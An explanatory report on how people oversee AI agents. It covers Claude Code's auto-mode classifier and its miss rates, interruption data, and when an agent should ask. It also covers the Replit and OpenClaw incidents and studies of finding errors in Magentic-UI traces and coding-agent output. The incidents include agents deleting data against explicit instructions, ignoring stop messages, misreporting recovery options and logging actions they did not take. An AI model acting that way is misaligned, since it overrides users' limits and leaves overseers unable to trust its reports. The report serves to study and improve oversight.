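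The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that errs towards blocking. Alone, it would have missed only 6.6% of the real overreach but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the filter flags, which lowers wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. By the formula in the first section, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the second stage makes the system better at telling overreach from ordinary actions. It also makes the system more likely to allow actions of either kind, so users get fewer interruptions but more overreach is missed.

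An independent test produced far worse figures. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code tasks with a clear goal but an unclear permitted scope or level of risk. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. One cause was that edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something, never reach the classifier. The classifier also couldn't distinguish authorised from unauthorised actions on these tasks. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, it blocked 29.7% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation and 31.9% of those that didn't.

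Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks, and they say their figures reflect a different workload and don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has also changed the system since they tested it in April. Still, users often give agents vague instructions, and those who rely on auto mode for such tasks may have much less protection than the 89% from the tester study suggests.

Even a very good classifier has trouble judging a command by its wording alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, but the command ran harmful code in one task and harmless code in the other. An AI reviewer that saw the whole conversation, but had no information about what the command did, blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. When the same reviewer also received a report of the command's effects in an isolated copy of the project,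 it blocked only 1.0% of them and let less harm through. Both kinds of error fell, so the reviewer had become better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. The test had no human reviewers, but a person who sees only the command faces the same problem.

### Does auto mode make real work safer?

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often an ordinary session in either mode ends in harm.

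Some of the evidence comes from outside companies working with Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode against artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack three Claude models in auto mode through text that they read, and every attempt failed.

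When auto mode came out in March, the software developer Simon Willison objected to relying on AI for protection against hijacking, because an AI model may not give the same answer every time (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Willison preferred a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits on which files and network addresses the agent can reach. In August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve actions constantly (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). But Willison noted that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hijacking.

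A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad command, which is an advantage if both people and classifiers miss some of them. But Anthropic notes that users have to configure it for each new capability, and that tasks which need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't check whether an action is what the user intended, so an agent with legitimate access to a database can delete the wrong records without leaving the sandbox.

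Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a substitute for careful review. Its March account says the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and its August announcement still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Users can write a rule that brings back the prompt for particular commands. This is the same kind of prompt as before, so to answer it usefully they may need to see more than the command, such as the files it would change or the records it would delete.

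## Interrupting, questioning and stopping an agent while it works

A user who stops approving actions one by one can still oversee an agent by watching it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how often people did this in Claude Code shortly before auto mode came out. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn is about 45 seconds.

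Anthropic concludes that users change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. Experienced users let the agent run and intervene when it needs correcting, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring.

### Do more interruptions mean closer monitoring?

The figures suggest that not all experienced users turn on automatic approval and stop monitoring the agent. But interruptions could rise even if nobody is watching more closely. A user who sees a permission prompt can object by refusing it. Without prompts, the user has to interrupt the agent instead, so some of the added interruptions may replace refusals.

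Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input from a person. Anthropic mentions this possibility, and in its data people interrupt more often on complex tasks. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

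Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. These were the most common:

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
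| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

About a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections, and these are the most likely to reflect careful monitoring. Someone who interrupts because the agent is slow may not have read any of its work. Anthropic doesn't report how many interruptions caught an error, or how many errors got through in uninterrupted turns. Without both figures, we can't tell whether experienced users are better at spotting errors or just quicker to interrupt.

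People can also intervene less often as results improve. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Agents also provide a safeguard when they stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that Claude has some ability to recognise when it is uncertain, though Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

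### When an agent should ask

The standard way to decide when software should ask the user comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft. The paper describes LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

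LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the outcomes have these values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If the probability that the user wants the appointment is 50%, acting is worth 0.5, doing nothing 0.7 and asking 0.85, so the program should ask. With these values, it should do nothing when the probability is below about 29%, ask between 29% and 89%, and act above 89%. Both thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require a higher probability before opening one.

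An agent about to take a risky step faces a similar choice. Let p be the chance that the action is unwanted, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of interrupting the user. Horvitz's analysis has no separate term for a user who approves the wrong thing, so we also need q, the chance that the user would catch the error. Acting without asking has an expected loss of p × L. Asking costs C every time and prevents the loss only when the user catches the error, so the agent should ask when

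p × q × L > C

Suppose an action has a 2% chance of being unwanted and would lose $5,000 if it is, and asking the user first costs $2 of their time. If the user always catches the error, asking prevents an expected loss of $100. If the user's chance of catching it, q, is 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, asking prevents an expected loss of only $13.60, which still justifies the $2. At the same 2% risk, the agent should ask a perfect reviewer whenever the possible loss exceeds $100, but should ask a reviewer like those testers only when it exceeds about $735.

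The rule doesn't account for what is lost when the user refuses good actions. If the user can't tell good actions from bad ones (d′ = 0), the agent could get the same protection by refusing some of its own actions at random. Approval fatigue may also lower q when the agent asks often.

The agent also has to estimate p, which is a harder problem. LookOut learned to do this from about 1,000 emails sorted by whether they called for the calendar. An agent that has misunderstood its task without detecting the mistake will underestimate p, so it won't ask if it follows the rule. Designers can guard against this by requiring approval whenever L is very large, however low the agent's estimate of p.

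Horvitz also recommends that a program do less when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. An agent unsure about deleting a file could move it to a temporary folder, which reduces the loss from a mistake without interrupting the user.

### Questions that make people check less

Agents also ask questions before they start, to find out what the user wants. A good question makes the agent less likely to do the wrong thing, but it may also make the user less inclined to check the result. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an online experiment with 180 people.

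Each participant used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Every decision had three parts, each combining a firm requirement with a preference the participant hadn't yet stated. The assistant asked half the participants about their preferences on two of the parts before answering, and gave the others an answer straight away.

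Each participant saw three answers the researchers had prepared, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that someone could install themselves, as they wished, but that would take two weeks to arrive when they needed it within one. Participants could find the error by comparing the answer with the list of requirements. They then accepted the answer unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed. The last two rows of the table apply the formulas from the first section to the acceptance rates.

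| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | −0.38 |

The small difference in d′ could easily be chance, so the questions mainly made people more willing to accept answers. This was partly a benefit, because people could reject a right answer simply because they disliked it, and the questions made the answers fit their preferences better. Requests for changes based on preference fell from 19% of answers to 11%. But people also accepted more answers that broke their own requirements.

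Most of that extra acceptance was of answers with errors on topics the assistant had asked about. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of these answers and 43% of answers with an error on the remaining topic, which is close to the 39% for people who were asked no questions.

Discussing a topic may make it feel settled. People who answered questions felt better understood and reported less need to double-check, although their trust ratings weren't significantly different. A paragraph that reflects someone's own choice may also look right to them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Nobody had to live with the decisions either, and people with more at stake might check more carefully.

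Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on the parts of an answer they asked the user about, because users are likely to examine those parts less. They also suggest that assistants follow the answer with a question that prompts users to compare it with their requirements.

### Replit: wrong information about recovery

When neither the agent's questions nor the user's checks prevent a mistake, the user has to limit the damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted the database that held the app's live data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

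The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. But Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

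Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when it deleted the data, but a model that is wrong about what its platform can restore may also be wrong about why it acted. Users need a way to check what can be restored without relying on the agent, such as a list of saved versions showing what each one contains.

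Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction, which the agent could fail to follow. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes that depend less on the agent following instructions. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, so that an agent building a new feature would not be working on live data. It also improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking the live code.

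### OpenClaw: a stop message that didn't stop the agent

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run on a user's computer and take instructions through chat apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting email.

Yue was away from the computer and tried to stop the agent by phone. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show Yue asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue ran to the computer and, as Tom's Hardware reported, killed the processes there. This account comes from Yue's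 own posts and screenshots, and TechCrunch could not verify what happened to the inbox (*A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*).

Yue said the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which removed the instruction to wait. Compaction shortens long conversations and can also erase restrictions in Claude Code. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had run well on a test inbox for weeks. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that Yue called moving from the test inbox to the real one a "rookie mistake". Yue's mental model from the trial was accurate for a small inbox, where compaction never became a problem.

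The rule for when to ask would not have helped much here either, because an agent that has lost the instruction to wait has little indication that the user doesn't want the emails deleted.

Within days, the project added more phrases to the list that aborts a run, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). Since the list already existed, Yue might have been able to stop the agent with a differently worded message.

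The current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* includes all three of Yue's orders, but a phrase only works if it is the whole message. "Stop deleting my email" isn't on the list, so by default OpenClaw would pass it to the model as guidance for its next step. Strict matching prevents accidental halts when a phrase such as "do not do that" appears inside an ordinary instruction, but it also misses some real attempts to stop the agent. Users can avoid this problem by choosing a setting in which any new message aborts the current run. A stop button would also work, and users wouldn't have to remember the right words.

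### Requests, halts and rollbacks

Yue's messages failed, but killing the processes worked. Lemkin's data came back, although the agent had said it couldn't. The controls involved work in different ways:

| Control | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request to stop | The model reads the message and decides what to do next | The model may see it too late, misunderstand it or carry on regardless |
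| Enforced halt | Software outside the model ends the run | Separate processes may keep running, and completed actions stay done |
| Rollback | Software restores an earlier saved state | It covers only what the software saved, and it also discards good work done since |

An interface can fail to show whether a message will end the run or only be read by the model. Yue was typing into an ordinary chat window, where the two looked the same. Even an enforced halt may leave background processes running. Under OpenClaw's instructions, the user has to ask the agent to run a kill command to end a process it has started, so stopping that process again depends on the agent's cooperation.

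Either kind of stop prevents less damage when the agent acts quickly. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026) carries a TechRadar report of a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a person who reacted as fast as the average driver in the takeover studies would still lose more than 1,000 files, and someone who needed ten seconds to find the chat window and type "stop" would lose well over 4,000. Protection against actions this fast has to come from a limit on what the agent can delete, set before it starts, or from a backup that can be restored afterwards.

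A reliable rollback also changes when the agent should ask. If it cuts the loss in the earlier example from $5,000 to $50, even a perfect reviewer would prevent an expected loss of only $1, less than the $2 cost of the interruption. The agent could act without asking and let the user judge the result, which is often easier than judging a command in advance. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But Claude made that estimate from individual actions, and a series of reversible steps can still be hard to undo.

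Someone also has to notice the mistake. Yue saw the deletions within minutes because the agent's commands were appearing on the phone. Replit's rollback discards all changes made after the saved point, including the user's own, so a user who discovers a missing table a week later may have to choose between restoring it and keeping a week's work.

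## Magentic-UI: showing people what an agent did

A user who was away while an agent worked has to look for its mistakes afterwards. Often the only evidence is the action trace, the record of the agent's plan, steps and screenshots. Microsoft Research used Magentic-UI, an open-source agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files, to study how well people find errors in these traces. People accepted many wrong answers even when they had the full trace. A redesigned display made them more confident but didn't help them catch more errors.

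### How Magentic-UI involves its user

Microsoft released Magentic-UI in May 2025 as a prototype for research on oversight. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes what the user can do at each stage. In the first, called co-planning, the agent writes a short list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and the agent doesn't act until the user accepts the plan. Co-planning should reveal misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix, and it lets users add what they know, such as that a laptop charger is officially sold only on the manufacturer's site.

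While the agent works, the user sees its browser live beside a text log. The user can pause the agent, use the browser directly and then hand control back. The agent can also ask for help, but only after trying to proceed without it. The developers chose this rule through informal testing because they had no data on when to interrupt users.

Approvals depend on whether an action can be undone. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed. Users can also require approval for every action, according to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*. When 12 people tried the system, they wanted to approve payments and emails, but half of them saw no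 need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

The action trace groups the agent's actions under the steps of the plan. Each group collapses to a short summary once the step is complete, and the user can open it to read every action and see the matching screenshots.

Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* introduced the successor to Magentic-UI in May 2026. The new system still shows users the agent's actions, lets them take over and asks for their approval. It plans one step at a time, so users presumably have less of a plan to check in advance. Microsoft also adjusted what triggers an approval request so that these requests no longer block useful work such as filling in forms.

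To test how much human help improves Magentic-UI's accuracy, Mozannar and colleagues simulated the user with a second language model, which had a human-written solution plan for each of 162 questions. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% of the questions correctly alone and 51.9% with the simulated user's help. Part of this gain may be the simulated user's own work, because it also supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to give one, which happened in 18% of tasks. The simulated user also never had to detect on its own that something had gone wrong, which is the hard part for a real overseer.

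### The aquarium tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of that harder part. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. In the first study, which seems to draw on the same sessions as the approval findings above, participants had the agent do three tasks at once: put a pizza in a shopping cart, collect recipes for tuna appetizers, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year.

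One of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers ended up wrong, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

The aquarium question needs only a few prices and some arithmetic, but in six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. Because the question covers four visits, each dollar of error in the five-year-old's ticket price changes the savings by four dollars, yet the final figure still looks normal.

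The agent had also made choices that the request left open. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different things: the average price, the highest price, or weekend prices only. Washington residents had separate prices, and only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived elsewhere, one because the agent raised it and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers accepted default choices like these unless a participant had asked for something else, so ten out of twelve is a lenient count.

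These are hidden assumptions, choices that affect the result but that the user doesn't know the agent has made. The assumption about residency seems to have depended on the website's layout. The aquarium's site had a box for residents to tick, which the agent left empty. The Seattle Children's Museum listed all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident. Co-planning doesn't help much with such assumptions, because the user and the agent may not know that residency matters until the agent reaches the ticket page. Asking about every such choice would wear people out, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues decided that the display should list the choices the agent had made.

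Participants also checked the agent's work in different ways. Several looked mainly at the final answer, and some opened the trace only if the answer looked odd. An estimated ticket price doesn't look odd, so it wouldn't prompt them to open the trace. One person saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Three shorter displays

Most participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tested three kinds of summary in the second study. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short written justification with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand, and the full trace stayed available.

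Participants judged finished tasks, and eight of them had been in the first study. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one. The table's counts and d′ are calculated from the published percentages, with the small-sample correction from the first section.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
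| Right answers accepted | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

People caught more wrong answers with the citation display than with the flowchart, but they also accepted fewer right ones. They could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well with either display, so the citations may just have made them more suspicious. Only the specification helped people do better at both catching wrong answers and accepting right ones.

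This is weak evidence for the specification, though, enough to justify further testing but not to rank the displays. Each display had its own tasks, so the specification's 65% rests on two wrong answers, which may have been easier to spot. People also spent over two minutes longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, so the extra checking could explain the result. For some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment.

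In their comments, half of the participants praised the list of assumptions. One ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent "seemed to be unable to find", whereas the other two displays suggested more confidence than the search justified. For the aquarium, showing this would mean stating next to the answer that the agent found no youth price.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

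When people in the second study accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was that the process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

A flowchart for the aquarium task would show the agent finding the daily prices, finding the price of the passes, multiplying by four and subtracting. A careful person would follow the same steps, but the chart would look identical whether the agent had read the youth price on the aquarium's website or made it up. So although a sensible process is good evidence that the plan was sound, it is poor evidence that every step worked. Looking at the process can still reveal a missing step. One participant caught an error because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required.

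Evidence on the screen could reassure people in the same way. Some people accepted a wrong answer because they could see supporting material, even though they hadn't opened all the screenshots. Another participant pointed out that citations only lead to pages the agent visited, so they can't reveal a better source that it didn't visit.

An agent's trace often contains evidence of its errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, including some by Magentic-One, the system on which Microsoft built Magentic-UI. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. An AI model annotated the traces, so these percentages depend on its accuracy. Still, they suggest that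 an agent's report should link to evidence both for and against its conclusions.

A simple text search showed that in 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs, a content filter had stopped the lead agent and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A user who read only that answer would not have known that the run had been interrupted.

### More confidence, but the same errors missed

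For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Users could now click on a requirement or assumption to see the relevant text and screenshot, and go from there to the website. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with the new interface and half with a copy of the old one. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

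The paper reports overall accuracy and average confidence. The counts below can be worked out from those averages.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence in right answers accepted (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence in wrong answers accepted (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
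| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

People missed as many errors with the new interface as with the old one. The whole improvement in accuracy comes from two right answers that people had rejected with the old interface. This raises d′ from about 1.4 to 2.2, but an increase that depends on two judgments could easily disappear in another sample.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the old interface, people felt less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones. That difference disappeared with the new interface, so their doubts were no longer a useful guide to which answers to recheck.

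The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick that looked like the result of a check. One participant complained that the display gave no degrees of confidence and seemed "100% confident".

With only twelve participants, the study can't establish how large any of these effects are. The standardised effect on confidence in wrongly accepted answers was 0.85, which counts as large, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the 22 ratings behind it came from at most 12 people. For accuracy, the interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. The speed gain is also uncertain. The design may still help, but any benefit was too small or too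 variable to detect with this sample.

People missed 22 of the 48 wrong answers across both interfaces, which is the finding that depends least on these comparisons. They were experienced users, had a complete trace, and knew their job was to judge whether the answer was correct. Many redid parts of the task in the browser, and several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life, so ordinary users may well miss more.

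### Checking the plan instead

If finished work is hard to check, users could focus on the plan instead. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight, in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions one by one, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws.

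Participants who couldn't edit the plans said they trusted good and flawed plans equally often, 87% of the time on average. Some of that trust did no harm, because the agent completed the credit card task about three-quarters of the time despite a flawed plan. But the plan for the currency task put two transactions into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. The agent never succeeded with that plan, yet at least 80% of these participants trusted it.

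Letting people edit the plan raised success on the currency task only from zero to between 10% and 13%. It also lowered the quality of good plans from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Part of this drop may come from the unusual plan format, which people had to learn in a short tutorial. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that the plans Claude Code's users reject are the bad ones. The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Better models write better plans, but people may find it even harder to spot a flaw in an otherwise excellent plan.

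Correcting the agent's actions as it worked was somewhat more useful. The plan for a trip to Japan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% to 23% when people could check each action, but checking made no clear difference on most other tasks.

The choice of itinerary, like the aquarium's residency box, came up only after the plan was complete. He et al. suggest showing the likely action next to each step of a plan, so that people can see what they are agreeing to. After the task, the agent's report should separate what it planned from what it did. If the plan included "Look up the youth ticket price" but the agent guessed the price, repeating that step in the report would be misleading.

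### Can another model find the hidden choices?

In the second and third Magentic-UI studies, researchers identified the agent's assumptions by hand. A product would need software to do this, and the agent's own summary may leave out the choices that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether a separate model, called a monitor, can find such assumptions in software projects.

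One part of the benchmark resembles the aquarium problem. The researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents for 100 projects, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions. The monitor saw the incomplete document and the finished code, and had to identify choices in the code that the document no longer specified. Scores combine the share of missing requirements the monitor found with the share of its findings that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The eight models scored between 0.12 and 0.49 when given the documents and code directly. Another part covers code that contradicts its written requirements but still passes the existing tests.

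The third part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor is given the session up to the objection and must identify the choice the user should have been asked about, citing one or two log entries as evidence. Depending on the model, it cited at least one of the right entries in 34% to 55% of sessions. Three models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the sessions but 42% on the longest third, where a person would need the help most.

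Sun and colleagues improved these results by reorganising the log before passing it to the monitor. Their software grouped each request with the actions and responses that followed, and linked every item to its source. The range across models rose to 37–61%, and the average on the longest sessions rose to about 53%. This suggests that links to evidence help automated monitors as well as people.

The benchmark may make the monitor's job look easier than it would be in practice. The monitor's instructions stated that every session contained a choice worth raising, so these scores don't show how often it would raise a false alarm in an ordinary session. Frequent false alarms could cause the same fatigue as permission prompts. The real sessions also include only choices that a user eventually noticed, whereas most people never noticed the aquarium assumptions. But six of the eight models ran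 with reasoning switched off, so current models might do considerably better.

Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in five research tasks. In each, Codex disclosed a problem that it didn't mention without the added review. In one case, a test of an online connection had passed by reusing a stored response, so nobody knew whether the live connection worked. The researchers selected these demonstrations, and nobody has yet tested whether such disclosures help people make better decisions.

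### A better report on the aquarium

A short report on the aquarium task could put the following directly under the answer:

| Part of the report | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | The family lives outside Washington; which day's ticket price the agent used; how the answer changes for residents |
| Not found | The youth ticket price; the figure used is an estimate |
| Evidence | A link from each price to the page it came from, and a warning if that isn't the aquarium's own site |

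The interface in the third study already had most of this content, yet people missed as many errors as before, so the details of the design probably matter. One is where the content appears, since many people read only the final answer. Participants also suggested putting the most important assumptions first and letting users change them. A user who could switch "non-resident" to "resident" and get a new total wouldn't have to find the mistake in the trace. None of the studies tested this.

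The evidence should also come from outside the agent's account wherever possible. In the one pizza order that went wrong, the participant had asked for garlic puffs and fries as well. The participant believed the log, which recorded that the agent had added three items, but the shopping cart contained only two.

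## Coding agents: finding defects that pass the tests

The shopping cart was better evidence than the agent's log because it showed the result of the agent's actions rather than the agent's record of them. Programmers can get similar evidence from automated tests, which run the code and compare its output with the expected result. But tests cover only the cases someone included, so code can pass all of them and still be wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues examined whether people find defects that tests miss when a coding agent gives them finished work. Participants usually missed the defects too, and they were usually confident that the code was fine.

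### The experiment

Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short programming tasks, such as merging overlapping class times or totalling members' bills. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. Before they could submit, their code had to pass checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

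The researchers decided in advance what the agent would produce:

| Agent's code | Result of the checks | How a participant could notice the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | There was no problem |
| Silent defect | Pass | By reading the code, or by testing the right requirement |
| Visible failure | Fail | By reading a comment that explained the failure |

Each person did one task of each kind in each of two rounds. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had turned out. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome.

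### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues separate how careful people feel from what they do and what they achieve:

| Dimension | What it means | How the study measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived oversight | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness, from 1 to 5 |
| Behavioural oversight | What they visibly did to check | Running code, rereading requirements, questioning the agent and similar actions |
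| Effective oversight | Whether the checking worked | Whether they fixed the defect |

People's confidence was a poor indicator of how effective their oversight was. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for the defects people fixed and 4.12 for the ones they missed.

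Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. People who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't check more than people who gave themselves low ratings.

Participants went beyond the mandatory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish successes from misses, so monitoring these signals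 would have been little help in detecting misses.

### A test that exposes the defect and one that doesn't

In the billing task, the code had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds as well. With some invented amounts, three possible tests would give these totals:

| Test | Correct code | Defective code |
|---|---|---|
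| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

Only the refund exposes the defect. The requirements mention cancellations, so testing a cancelled charge is sensible, but the defective code gives the right answer in that case. A passing test is good evidence that code is correct only if defective code would probably have failed it.

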